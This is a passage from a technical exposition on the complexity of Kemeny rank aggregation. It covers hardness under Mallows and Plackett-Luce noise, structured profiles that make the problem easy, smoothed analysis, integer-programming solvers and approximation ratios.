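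Setting φ = 1/(4m²) fixes this. We saw that a draw reverses any given pair of the central ranking with probability at most φ/(1 + φ), which is less than φ. So the m(m − 1)/2 pairs together change the expected distance by less than m²/2 · 1/(4m²) = 1/8, and the threshold (d + 1/2)/4 works here too.

The conference version by Li and colleagues states the same theorem, with the same range for φ, and refers readers to the full version for the proofs. The theorem is correct, since both repairs are small.

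### Three components are enough

The same argument works for any fixed number k of voters if we replace 4 by k in the threshold and in the choice of φ. Peters and Madarasi proved in 2026 that Kemeny's problem is NP-complete for three voters, so the recommendation problem is NP-complete for mixtures of three Plackett-Luce or three Mallows models.

For the voters abc, bca and cab, each of the three Plackett-Luce components gives weights 6561, 81 and 1 to its voter's first, second and third choices. In the mixture, a is above b with probability 0.659, compared with 2/3 among the voters, and the same holds for b above c and c above a. The expected distance is 1.341 for the ranking abc and 1.659 for acb. To test whether a total distance of 4 is possible, we use the threshold 4.5/3 = 1.5, which lies between these two values.

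### Two components

Finding the closest ranking is easy for two voters, so this reduction cannot show that the problem is hard for mixtures with two components. Li and colleagues leave that case open, and we work out part of it here.

Take two Plackett-Luce components with equal shares. Let a and b have weights u(a) and u(b) in the first component and v(a) and v(b) in the second. In the mixture, a is above b with probability at least 1/2 when

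u(a)/(u(a) + u(b)) + v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)) ≥ 1.

We move the second fraction to the right, where it becomes v(b)/(v(a) + v(b)), and multiply out. Two terms cancel, and what remains is

**u(a) · v(a) ≥ u(b) · v(b).**

A majority therefore prefers the alternative with the larger product of its two weights, so the majorities cannot form a cycle. Sorting the alternatives by this product gives a best ranking.

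The closest ranking is also easy to find for a mixture of two Mallows components with equal shares and the same φ. In each component, the probability p that a is above b grows with the number of places a is ahead of b in the central ranking. If a is instead behind b by the same number of places, the probability is 1 − p. So when the components disagree about a and b, the one with the larger gap between them determines the majority. The majority therefore prefers the alternative with the smaller sum of places in the two central rankings, and sorting by that sum gives a closest ranking.

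The best ranking need not be either group's central ranking. Suppose the central rankings are abc and bca. Without noise, the rankings abc, bac and bca tie for best, as the first section showed. Adding up places in the two central rankings gives 4 for a, 3 for b and 5 for c, so only bac is best when φ is strictly between 0 and 1. With φ = 1/2, its expected distance is 1.238, while abc and bca both have 1.333.

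Cycles can occur if the shares or the noise levels differ. The numbers in the first row of the table are natural logarithms of the Plackett-Luce weights. The other rows have two extra alternatives, x and y, which create larger gaps between a, b and c.

| Components | First group | Second group | P(a above b) | P(b above c) | P(c above a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, unequal shares | 60%: a 2, c 1, b 0 | 40%: b 4, c 2, a 0 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
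| Mallows, unequal shares | 58%: acbxy, φ = 0.3 | 42%: bxcya, φ = 0.3 | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.506 |
| Mallows, unequal noise | 50%: abcxy, φ = 0.3 | 50%: cxbya, φ = 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.505 |

In the Plackett-Luce example, the larger group mildly prefers a to c and c to b, while the smaller group strongly prefers b to c and c to a. The smaller group therefore wins on those two pairs, where the larger group is least certain. The larger group prefers a to b strongly enough to win on that pair.

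The smaller probabilities of the three pairs add up to 1.437. Every ranking must reverse at least one arrow of the cycle, and the two weakest arrows each have a margin of 0.027, so the smallest expected distance is 1.437 + 0.027 = 1.464. The rankings abc and cab both achieve it. The typical rankings of the two groups have slightly larger expected distances, 1.492 for acb and 1.508 for bca.

A cycle is necessary but not sufficient for hardness. Whether the recommendation problem is NP-hard for two components with unequal shares is an open question. A proof of hardness would have to use noisy components. For example, suppose the larger group has a 60 percent share and agrees with its typical ranking on each pair with probability above 5/6. Since 0.6 · 5/6 = 1/2, the group alone gives that ranking a majority on every pair, which makes it the best ranking.

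### How noise changes the best ranking

The two-group example with abc and bca shows that noise can affect which ranking is best. Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, studied this effect for voters who are unsure of their own preferences. They model each voter as a probability distribution over rankings and look for the ranking that minimises the expected total distance to the voters' rankings. This is mathematically the same as the recommendation problem for a mixture with one equally weighted component per voter, because the expected total for n voters is n times the expected distance to one draw from the mixture.

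Only pairwise probabilities matter, so such a voter doesn't have to describe a whole distribution. Procaccia and Shah suggest asking questions like "how likely is it that you prefer x to y?"

If all voters are Mallows models with the same φ, and φ is close enough to 0, the best ranking is the Kemeny ranking of their central rankings, apart from ties. This can fail for larger φ. Procaccia and Shah give an example with five voters, three with the central ranking 123 and two with 312. The Kemeny ranking is 123, because three of the five prefer 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, and all five prefer 1 to 2. They report that the best ranking for φ close to 1 is 312, but a direct calculation gives 132, which replaces 123 as the best ranking when φ is above (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38.

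The switch happens because the two voters with typical ranking 312 have 3 two places above 2, while the other three have 2 only one place above 3. A Mallows voter is more certain about the order of two alternatives when they are further apart in the voter's typical ranking. When φ is 1/2, the first two voters each rank 3 above 2 with probability 0.762, and the other three each rank 2 above 3 with probability 0.667. The expected number of voters who rank 3 above 2 is therefore 2.52 out of 5, a narrow majority.

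Procaccia and Shah also worked out what happens as φ approaches 1. If φ is 1 − ε and a is g places above b in a voter's central ranking, the probability that this voter prefers a is about 1/2 + ε(2g + 1)/12. When we add this up over all voters, the margin of a over b is proportional to

**2 · (Borda score of a − Borda score of b) + (voters with a above b − voters with b above a).**

The Borda rule ranks alternatives by a total called the Borda score, which is counted here over the central rankings. The best ranking is therefore a compromise between the Borda rule and Kemeny's rule.

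With three voters, the Borda part of the formula outweighs the second part unless the two Borda scores are equal. If a has the higher score, the Borda part is at least 2. At least one voter must also put a above b, so the second part is at least −1. Three very noisy groups are therefore easy when no two Borda scores tie, because we can sort by Borda score. How close φ has to be to 1 depends on the number of alternatives.

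### What it costs to ignore the noise

A site could also ignore the noise and use a Kemeny ranking of the central rankings. Procaccia and Shah prove that its expected total distance to the voters' actual rankings is at most three times the minimum. Let K be its total distance to the central rankings, and let X be the expected total distance from the central rankings to the voters' actual rankings. By the triangle inequality, the Kemeny ranking's expected total distance to the voters' actual rankings is at most K + X.

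The minimum is at least X, because no ranking is closer to a single voter's draws than that voter's central ranking. It is also at least K − X, because every ranking has a total distance of at least K to the central rankings, and the noise can reduce this by at most X. If K is at most 2X, then K + X is at most 3X. If K is more than 2X, then K + X is less than 3(K − X). The factor is at most 3 in both cases.

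The factor can come arbitrarily close to 3. Suppose slightly fewer than half of the voters are certain of one ranking, and the rest are almost completely unsure but lean very slightly towards its reverse. The Kemeny ranking of the central rankings is then the reverse, which contradicts the certain voters on every pair and barely benefits the others.

The losses were much smaller on real rankings. Procaccia and Shah took five collections of rankings, including preferences about films, sushi and university courses, and turned each ranking into a Mallows model with a random φ between 0 and 1. Ignoring the noise increased the expected total distance by at most about 1 percent. The increase is small partly because most of the total is unavoidable, since noisy voters disagree with any ranking on many pairs. When Procaccia and Shah subtracted the expected number of voters on the smaller side of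 each pair, ignoring the noise often raised the remaining distance from zero to a positive number. They simulated the uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show how unsure real voters are.

### Hardness with a fixed amount of noise

The reduction from Kemeny's problem uses groups with almost no internal disagreement. With m = 100 alternatives, φ = 1/(4m²) is 1/40,000. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the problem is still hard when φ is fixed at a value such as 1/2. We can settle this with the blocks of copies from the previous sections.

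Suppose three voters each rank m alternatives. We replace each alternative with L copies, with the copies in the same order in all three rankings. We then use the resulting rankings as the central rankings of three Mallows components with equal shares. As before, the copies multiply the smallest total distance by L².

This relies on scattering the copies of an alternative never lowering the cost. Peters sketches a short proof that differs from Conitzer's. Starting from a ranking with scattered copies, we pick one copy of each alternative at random and put the blocks in the order of the picked copies. For any two alternatives a and b, the chance that the picked copy of a is above the picked copy of b equals the proportion of pairs of copies that the scattered ranking put in that order. The expected cost between blocks therefore stays the same, so at least one block order is no worse than the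 scattered ranking.

We now bound the average distance between a draw and its central ranking. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) describes a well-known way to generate a draw. We go through the central ranking from the top and insert each alternative into the list so far. The bottom place is the most likely, and each place further up is φ times as likely as the one below it. Each insertion adds one disagreement for every alternative the new one is placed above, which is at most φ/(1 − φ) disagreements on average. With mL alternatives, the expected distance from a draw to its central ranking is therefore at most mLφ/(1 − φ).

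By the triangle inequality, the noise changes the expected distance of any proposed ranking by no more than this amount. One more disagreement between the original voters and the proposed ranking adds L²/3. The noise grows in proportion to L and the disagreement in proportion to L², so we only have to make L large enough. If

**L > 6mφ/(1 − φ),**

the noise is less than half of L²/3, and the threshold L²(d + 1/2)/3 separates a total distance of d from d + 1. For φ = 1/2, slightly more than 6m copies of each alternative are enough. The recommendation problem is therefore NP-hard for three Mallows components with any fixed φ below 1.

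The same holds for Plackett-Luce components in which each alternative has r times the weight of the next, for any fixed r above 1. A draw reverses two alternatives that are g places apart with probability 1/(1 + rᵍ), so when r = 2 it reverses two neighbours a third of the time. The expected distance from a draw to the typical ranking is less than mL/(r − 1), which is the Mallows bound with φ = 1/r.

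A fixed φ still means little noise on a long list. With φ = 1/2 and a thousand alternatives, a draw and its central ranking on average disagree about fewer than a thousand of the 499,500 pairs. The argument fails if φ approaches 1 as the list grows, so that each group stays divided over a fixed proportion of pairs. It also fails if the largest Plackett-Luce weight stays within, say, ten times the smallest. Each pair then has at least a 1/11 chance of being reversed in a draw, and adding copies increases the noise as fast as the disagreement. It is unclear whether the problem is hard for such groups.

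### More than one suggestion

When the groups differ a lot, even the best single ranking may suit nobody very well. In *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, Clémençon and Irurozki (2026) call such a ranking "far too crude" a summary in many cases. They propose dividing the possible rankings into several parts and summarising each part by its own Kemeny ranking and the part's probability.

The COAST algorithm builds the parts with a decision tree. It starts with a single Kemeny ranking for all the data and repeatedly splits the data by whether one chosen alternative ranks above another. Further splits describe the data more closely but leave fewer rankings in each part for estimating its probability. Finding a Kemeny ranking within a part can still be hard, unless the pairwise probabilities there are stochastically transitive.

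Clémençon and Irurozki split a population into groups to describe it, but a voting site could use the same kind of split to choose a starting order for each user. In the Plackett-Luce example with shares of 60 and 40 percent, the best single starting order has an expected distance of 1.464. Suppose the site first asks whether the user prefers a or b. The best starting order is then acb for users who answer a and bca for users who answer b. These are the typical rankings of the two groups, and using them reduces the expected distance to 0.388.

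## Which preferences make the problem easy: agreement, structure and noise

In the hard profiles for three voters, every pair of alternatives splits the voters 2 to 1. Two voters therefore disagree on two thirds of all pairs on average, the maximum possible for three rankings. Real voters may agree far more, so we can't tell whether a profile is hard from the number of voters alone.

### When more than two thirds agree on every pair

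Suppose more than two thirds of the n voters agree on the order of every pair of alternatives. If the majorities formed a cycle a → b → c → a, each arrow would have more than 2n/3 votes, for a total of more than 2n. But each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows, so the total is at most 2n. Therefore, no three alternatives can form a cycle.

Ruling out cycles of three also rules out longer ones. If a longer cycle starts a → b → c, the arrow between a and c must go from a to c, because an arrow from c to a would complete a cycle of three. We can then skip b and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this would eventually give a cycle of three, which is impossible.

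So some ranking follows every majority. Any other ranking reverses at least one majority, and each reversal adds that majority's margin to the ranking's total disagreement with the votes. The majority order is therefore the only Kemeny ranking. A computer can find it by counting the votes on each pair, in about n · m² steps.

Exactly two thirds is not enough, as Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier, in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, show with the voters abc, bca and cab. Madarasi proved that the problem is in fact NP-complete from that point down. Let the *support* of a pair be the number of voters on its larger side. For every fixed n of at least 3, if every pair has support at least s, Kemeny's decision problem is

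**NP-complete when 3s ≤ 2n, and easy when 3s > 2n.**

When s is more than n/2, we build the hard profiles from three voters who split 2 to 1 on every pair of alternatives. We copy each of their rankings 2s − n times and add 2n − 3s pairs of opposite rankings, which leaves the Kemeny rankings unchanged. For ten voters and s = 6, we use two copies of each ranking and two opposite pairs. The copies split 4 to 2 and the opposite pairs split 2 to 2, so the ten voters split 6 to 4 on every pair of alternatives.

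| Voters | Highest minimum support with hard profiles | Lowest minimum support that makes every profile easy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 66 | 67 |

With four voters, the problem can be hard only if some pairs are tied, with a support of 2, and others have a majority. If no pair is tied, every pair has a support of at least 3, which is 75 percent, and the problem is easy. If every pair is tied, all rankings have the same total distance. The hard profiles in the 2001 proof contain only ties and 3-to-1 majorities.

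A profile below the threshold can still be easy. If the majorities contain no cycle, the closest ranking is as easy to find when they are 51 percent as when they are 90 percent.

### Agreement about a single alternative

Voters often agree about some alternatives but not others. Suppose there is an alternative x such that, for each other alternative, at least three quarters of the voters agree on whether it ranks above or below x. Let A be the alternatives that these majorities put above x, and B those they put below it. If a is in A and b is in B, at least three quarters of the voters put a above x and at least three quarters put x above b. At least half the voters must do both, so they put a above b.

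If a ranking has x on the wrong side of some alternative, we can reduce its total distance by moving all of A to the top, followed by x and then B, while keeping the order within A and within B. If this changes the order of an alternative a in A and an alternative b in B, it puts a above b, which at least half of the voters prefer. It also corrects at least one comparison with x, which makes the total distance strictly smaller. Every Kemeny ranking therefore has A above x and x above B, so we can rank A and B separately.

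Three quarters is the lowest threshold for which this works. For example, suppose two voters have the ranking xyabcd, three have abcdxy and two have yabcdx. In each comparison with x, five of the seven voters, or 71 percent, agree, and x beats y. But y beats each of a, b, c and d by 4 to 3, and each of those beats x by 5 to 2. Putting y above x goes against one majority, which adds 3 disagreements with voters, and breaks all the cycles. Keeping x above y means going against at least four other majorities, which adds at least 4. The only Kemeny ranking is therefore yabcdx, which puts y above x despite the 5 to 2 majority for x.

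Betzler and colleagues use a similar example with two alternatives in place of a, b, c and d. Their calculation contains an error, and two alternatives are enough only for thresholds below 70 percent. Their theorem is still correct, because adding more alternatives in the middle makes the example work for any threshold below three quarters. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) extends the three-quarters rule to fix the order of more pairs.

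### The cyclic part of the margins

Narrow majorities cause difficulty only when they form cycles. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, separates every margin into two parts to isolate the cycles. The first part of the margin of a over b is

**2 · (Borda score of a − Borda score of b) / m,**

which always adds up to zero around a cycle. What remains is the *cyclic part*, which is a sum of cycles.

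If five of nine voters have the ranking abc and the other four have cab, the Borda scores are 14 for a, 5 for b and 8 for c.

| Comparison | Margin | Part from Borda scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| b over c | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| c over a | −1 | −4 | 3 |

The majorities follow abc, which is the Kemeny ranking, while the Borda ranking is acb. Zwicker calls such a cycle "hidden" because it appears only after we remove the first part.

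If the cyclic part is zero, the Borda ranking follows every majority and is therefore a Kemeny ranking. Kemeny's problem is still NP-hard at the other extreme, where the margins are purely cyclic and all Borda scores tie. Kévin Perrot and Trung Van Pham proved in 2015 that feedback arc set is NP-hard even on graphs in which every point has as many incoming arrows as outgoing ones. The four-voter construction turns such a graph into four rankings that give every alternative the same Borda score.

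Zwicker's own theorems are about a more general rule that sorts the alternatives into ordered classes, as a committee might sort job applicants into strong, middle and weak. With two classes, a cycle goes down from the top class as often as it comes back up, so the cyclic part cancels and the problem is easy. With three classes, a cycle can take two steps down and one step up. The problem is then NP-hard, even if the majorities contain no cycle. When they contain none, finding a full ranking is easier than sorting into three classes.

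### Few alternatives, or voters who nearly agree

The running time of a *fixed-parameter algorithm* grows explosively only with one number, so the algorithm is fast whenever that number is small. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) covers four such numbers: the number of alternatives, the smallest total distance, and the largest and the average distance between two voters.

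The method fills in a table with one entry for each subset of the m alternatives. The entry is the smallest possible number of disagreements about pairs within the subset. To compute it, we try each member x in first place, count the disagreements caused by putting x above the rest, and add the entry for the subset without x. We keep the smallest total.

With the voters abc, bca and cab, putting a first contradicts one voter about b and two about c, which adds 3 to the distance. The entry for b and c is 1, so the best ranking that starts with a has a total distance of 4. Starting with b or c also gives 4.

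This takes time proportional to 2ᵐ · n · m². For twenty alternatives, the table has about a million entries, compared with 2.4 quintillion possible rankings. Each additional alternative doubles the size of the table. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) describes a version that stores several rankings in each entry, so it finds several of the best rankings instead of one.

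A long list can also be easy if the voters nearly agree. Let d be the average Kendall tau distance between two voters, rounded up. In 2009, Nadja Betzler and four co-authors published an algorithm that is fast when d is small. It works because no alternative in a Kemeny ranking can be far from its average place in the voters' rankings.

This holds because some voter's own ranking has an average distance of at most d to the other voters' rankings. A Kemeny ranking is at least as close to all the voters' rankings on average, so its average distance to them is less than d. If two rankings disagree about t pairs, each alternative's place differs by at most t between them. So each alternative's place in the Kemeny ranking is less than d away from its average place in the voters' rankings.

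Now consider one place in the Kemeny ranking, say the 50th. Only alternatives whose average place is within d of 50 can occupy it. Each of them has a place within 2d of 50 in the Kemeny ranking, so there are fewer than 4d of them. For every other alternative, we already know whether it comes before or after the 50th place. Instead of all 2ᵐ sets, the table therefore needs at most 2⁴ᵈ = 16ᵈ sets for each place. The running time is proportional to

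**16ᵈ · d² · n² · m² · log m.**

For d = 5, there are about a million sets for each place, however long the list is. For d = 20, there are about 10²⁴, far too many to process. With a thousand alternatives, d = 5 means that two voters disagree, on average, about the order of five of the 499,500 pairs. The algorithm therefore suits voters who are close to unanimous.

The three-quarters rule also limits how many alternatives can be in dispute. Each pair on which neither side reaches three quarters adds more than 3/8 to the average distance d, so there are fewer than 8d/3 such pairs, and they involve fewer than 16d/3 alternatives. Betzler and colleagues state a weaker limit of 11d. We can place all the other alternatives immediately.

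Betzler and colleagues mention that the problem remains NP-hard even when the positions voters give an alternative span a range of only two on average. Adding many alternatives that every voter ranks last, in the same order, lowers this average without making the other alternatives easier to rank.

### One line or two dimensions

Structure in the preferences can rule out cycles even when the majorities are narrow. In a single-peaked profile, for example, the alternatives lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction, so no voter ranks the middle one of any three alternatives last.

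Suppose the majorities formed a cycle a → b → c → a, and b were the middle one of the three. Every voter who ranks a above b must rank c last. A majority ranks a above b, so a majority also ranks a above c, which contradicts the arrow from c to a.

With an odd number of voters, the majorities then form a ranking, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes. An even number can produce ties, but a similar argument shows that the strict majorities contain no cycle, so the problem is still easy.

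A profile is *single-crossing* if we can line up the voters so that the preference between any two candidates changes at most once from one end to the other. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter agrees with the majority on every pair, so her ranking is the Kemeny ranking.

If the order of a pair may change twice, this advantage disappears. *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections* (2022) proves that such profiles can have any margins that are all even or all odd, so Kemeny's problem is NP-hard for them. With three voters, there are only two steps from the first to the last, so no pair can change more than twice. Every three-voter profile is therefore two-crossing, and the three-voter theorem now strengthens the 2022 result by showing that the problem is NP-hard even with three voters.

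A *two-dimensional Euclidean* profile places voters and alternatives at points in a plane, and each voter ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest. If a, b and c are at the corners of an equilateral triangle and one voter is near each corner, slightly towards the next, their rankings are abc, bca and cab, which produce a Condorcet cycle. Escoffier and colleagues proved that Kemeny's problem is NP-complete for these profiles, even if the input includes the positions of all the points.

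According to *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025), one reason this is possible is that the Kemeny ranking need not match any point in the plane. The problem becomes easy if we only accept rankings that a voter in the plane could have. The points at equal distance from two alternatives form a line, so twenty alternatives give 190 lines, which divide the plane into at most 18,146 regions. All voters in a region have the same ranking, so a computer can try one ranking per region.

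The problem also remains hard in general when preferences are single-peaked on a tree rather than a line. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* describes how adding one alternative that every voter ranks first makes any profile single-peaked on a star, with the new alternative in the centre and all the others around it. The original alternatives are still as hard to rank as before.

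### Does random noise remove the hard cases?

The hard profiles are carefully arranged, so one might expect a little randomness in the voters' rankings to make the problem easy. *Smoothed analysis*, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced, tests this idea. An adversary chooses an input, random noise alters it, and we measure the expected running time for the adversary's worst choice.

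In *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings*, Xia and Zheng (2020) applied this to Kemeny's rule. In their framework, the adversary picks a probability distribution for each voter, such as a Mallows model with φ = 1/2 and any central ranking. Each voter's ranking is then an independent draw from that distribution.

They proved that no algorithm has a polynomial expected running time for every choice by the adversary, unless NP = RP. *RP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised method never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it at least half the time. Few researchers expect RP to equal NP. The theorem covers Mallows noise with any fixed φ between 0 and 1, and also a class of Plackett-Luce models.

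In their proof, the adversary uses so many voters that the noise averages out. Suppose equal numbers of voters have the central rankings abc, bca and cab, with φ = 1/2. On average, 52.4 percent of voters put a above b, and the same share put b above c and c above a. With 10,000 voters, each expected margin is 476 and the random deviation is typically about 90, so the majority cycle almost certainly remains.

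Xia and Zheng combine many such cycles to reproduce a hard graph. With Mallows noise, their construction needs about m¹¹ voters, which is 100 billion for ten alternatives. We can reach the same conclusion for three voters by using the blocks of copies from the previous section, which make the noise small compared with a single disagreement in the original problem. With enough copies, we can still recover the answer to that problem from a Kemeny ranking of the three noisy rankings with high probability.

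Xia and Zheng also found a case that is typically easy for the algorithm with running time 16ᵈ. The average distance between the central rankings must grow no faster than log m + log n, the average φ must be at most proportional to (log m + log n)/m², and there must be at least on the order of m⁴ voters. The average distance between the noisy rankings is then small enough, with high probability, for the algorithm to run in polynomial time.

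These conditions are strict, and many profiles that violate them are easy for another reason. Suppose 200 voters' rankings of twenty alternatives are drawn independently from a Mallows distribution with φ = 1/2. On average, two voters disagree about far too many pairs for the 16ᵈ algorithm to be practical. But there is a more than 99 percent chance that, for every pair, a majority of voters agrees with the central ranking, in which case the central ranking is the Kemeny ranking.

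Xia and Zheng showed that even trying all m! rankings counts as fast under another definition of smoothed running time, by Markus Bläser and Bodo Manthey.

### Populations split into groups

Suppose a population is divided into groups, and everyone within a group has the same ranking. If one group contains more than half the population, its ranking is the Kemeny ranking. With three equal groups, the majority on any pair where they differ is exactly two thirds. The two-thirds condition requires more than that, so it holds only if all three groups have the same ranking. With ten equal groups, the condition holds if at least seven agree on each pair, and the seven can differ from pair to pair. Many groups with overlapping views can therefore be easier to combine than three groups with different rankings.

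The difficulty also depends on how many alternatives the groups disagree about. If three groups rank a hundred alternatives and differ only in how they order fifteen neighbouring ones, the table for those fifteen has 32,768 entries, and the other 85 add almost no work.

Surveying more people doesn't make the problem easier if the groups' typical rankings form overlapping cycles. A larger sample only measures the majorities more precisely, including those that form the cycles. If all the groups' preferences are single-peaked on the same left-right line, no cycles can arise, however many groups there are. If a second issue divides the population differently, cycles become possible again.

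## Computing a ranking anyway: exact solvers, approximations and the difficulty of checking

A general-purpose solver can often find a Kemeny ranking even if a profile fits none of these easy cases. In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, Phung and Hamel (2025) used a laptop to find Kemeny rankings for about 5,300 profiles from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. These profiles had between 20 and 1,080 alternatives. Only four other profiles exceeded the 300-second limit.

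### One variable per pair

The solver needs the problem in the form of an *integer program*, which consists of whole-number variables, linear conditions on them and a linear cost to minimise. For every two alternatives a and b, let x(a,b) be 1 if the ranking puts a above b and 0 if it doesn't, so that x(b,a) = 1 − x(a,b). The total distance is then the sum, over all pairs, of

**x(a,b) · (voters with b above a) + x(b,a) · (voters with a above b).**

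Some choices of zeros and ones don't describe a ranking, because they put a above b, b above c and c above a. We exclude them by requiring x(a,b) + x(b,c) + x(c,a) ≤ 2 for every three alternatives, once for each direction around the cycle. Excluding cycles of three also excludes longer ones, as we saw in the previous section, so we need no other conditions. There are 4,950 variables and 323,400 conditions with 100 alternatives, rising to 499,500 variables and 332 million conditions with 1,000.

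The solver first allows the variables to take any value between 0 and 1. This *relaxation* can be solved quickly, and its minimum is a lower bound on the true one because it still permits every ranking. For the voters abc, bca and cab, the total distance is 6 − (x(a,b) + x(b,c) + x(c,a)). The condition on the triple makes this at least 4, so abc, with a total of 4, is a Kemeny ranking.

If the solution of the relaxation contains a fraction such as x(a,b) = 1/2, the solver splits the problem into two versions, one with x(a,b) = 0 and one with x(a,b) = 1. The solver discards a version once its lower bound is no better than the best ranking found so far. The number of versions can grow exponentially, but in Phung and Hamel's tests the commercial solver Gurobi routinely finished without splitting the problem.

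The program also solves the recommendation problem if we replace the numbers of voters with pairwise probabilities.

### Shrinking the problem first

Phung and Hamel reduce the problem before they run the solver. The solver can rank two groups of alternatives separately if every alternative in one beats every alternative in the other, by the extended Condorcet criterion from the section on four voters. This doesn't help with alternatives connected by majority cycles, so Phung and Hamel also look for pairs whose order is certain despite the cycles.

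Five voters rank three candidates abc, abc, cab, cab and bca. The majorities form a cycle, in which a beats b by 4 to 1, b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 3 to 2. If a ranking puts b above a, moving b to just below a removes a net 3 disagreements over that pair. The move may also take b past c, which adds a net 1. The total falls either way, so no Kemeny ranking puts b above a.

In general, suppose a beats b, but a ranking puts b above a with a group Z between them. We could move b down past Z and a, or move a up past Z and b. Either move lowers the total by the margin of a over b, but also reverses the order of the one moved and everything in Z. If, for every possible Z, at least one of the moves lowers the total overall, then a is above b in every Kemeny ranking.

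There are usually too many possible groups to try them all. For each alternative that could be in Z, Phung and Hamel instead take a weighted average of the amounts it would add to the total under the two moves. They then add up only the positive averages. If some weighting makes this sum smaller than the margin of a over b, at least one move lowers the total whatever Z is. Each pair they settle this way limits which alternatives can lie between other pairs, so they repeat the test until it settles no more pairs.

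They also settle the order of some other pairs in a way that holds in at least one Kemeny ranking, but not necessarily in all of them. The table shows averages for the PrefLib profiles with the least agreement, where the best-fitting Mallows model has φ above 0.9.

| Alternatives | Profiles | Pairs settled | Time | Time without settling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–120 | 51 | 76% | 0.9 seconds | 10 seconds |
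| 121–160 | 36 | 75% | 2.0 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 161–700 | 199 | 97% | 2.2 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 321–1,080 (largest group above 200) | 569 | 96% | 3.5 seconds | not tested |

Building the integer program in Python took more than half of the time in the last column, so a more efficient implementation might narrow the difference.

Phung and Hamel also generated 2,400 random profiles of 100 alternatives from Mallows models. The solver ran out of time on only four, all with five voters and φ = 0.98, which is close to no agreement. Settling most pairs doesn't always split the alternatives into small groups. With 500 alternatives, ten voters and φ = 0.95, they settled 95 percent of the pairs, but the largest remaining group contained 498 alternatives on average.

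With few alternatives, the table over subsets from the previous section can replace the integer program, but for 30 alternatives it already needs about a billion entries.

These successes don't contradict the hardness theorems, which use much larger profiles with far more carefully arranged cycles. Madarasi's profile would require 1.9 billion variables even for the complete graph on five vertices.

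### Fast methods with a guarantee

When exact methods are too slow, we can look for a ranking whose total distance is provably close to the minimum. The *approximation ratio* of a method is the largest factor by which its total can exceed the minimum. The last column of the table shows the information each method needs to solve the recommendation problem for a distribution.

| Method | How it works | Ratio | Needed for a distribution |
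|---|---|---|---|
| Random voter | Returns the ranking of a voter chosen at random | 2 on average | A random draw |
| Spearman's footrule | Minimises the total number of places moved | 2 | Probability of each place for each alternative |
| Borda | Sorts by average place | 5 | Pairwise probabilities |
| Copeland | Sorts by number of majorities won | 4 | Pairwise probabilities |
| Pivot sorting | Repeatedly compares everything with one random alternative | 2 on average | Pairwise probabilities |
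| Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy | Combines sampling with division into smaller lists | 1 + ε for any ε > 0 | Pairwise probabilities |

**Random voter.** Let K be the smallest total distance, and let d₁, …, dₙ be the distances from the n voters to a Kemeny ranking, so that they add up to K. By the triangle inequality, voter i's ranking is at distance at most dᵢ + dⱼ from voter j's. If we add this up over all i and j that differ, each distance appears 2(n − 1) times. The average total distance of a voter's ranking is therefore at most

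**(2 − 2/n) · K.**

For three voters the factor is 4/3, and it cannot be lower in general. If the voters' rankings are bacdef, abdcef and abcdfe, the Kemeny ranking is abcdef, with a total distance of 3, while each voter's own ranking has a total distance of 4. A similar argument shows that a ranking drawn at random from a distribution has, on average, at most twice the smallest expected distance.

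**Spearman's footrule.** Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule distance between two rankings is at least their Kendall tau distance and at most twice that. A Kemeny ranking therefore has a total footrule distance of at most 2K. The ranking that minimises total footrule distance has a total no larger than this, so its total Kendall tau distance is also at most 2K. A computer can find this ranking quickly, as we saw in the first section.

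Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved the ratio of 5 for Borda in 2010, and *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) gives a version of the argument. Let D be the average distance from a Kemeny ranking to the voters' rankings, which is the smallest possible for any ranking. An alternative's place in a Kemeny ranking differs from its average place among the voters by at most the average number of disagreements that involve it. Every disagreement involves two alternatives, so these differences add up to at most 2D.

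Borda's rule sorts by average place, which minimizes the sum of the differences, so its sum is also at most 2D. The Borda ranking is therefore at footrule distance at most 4D from the Kemeny ranking. Kendall tau distance never exceeds footrule distance, so by the triangle inequality, the Borda ranking's average Kendall tau distance to the voters is at most D + 4D = 5D.

Li and colleagues use this result for the uniform distribution and for mixtures of Plackett-Luce or Mallows models. Copeland's ratio of 4 also holds for these distributions, because Phung and Hamel's proof works for voters with different weights, and a distribution is equivalent to a set of weighted voters, one for each possible ranking. For pairwise weights that don't come from rankings, they prove only a ratio of 9.

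**Pivot sorting.** Ailon, Charikar and Newman's method resembles quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. We choose a random alternative as the *pivot*, place the alternatives that beat it above it and the rest below, then repeat this within each part. Any pair that includes the pivot ends up in its majority order, and no ranking can do better on that pair. The sort goes against a majority only when the pivot forms a cycle with two other alternatives and separates those two in the wrong order.

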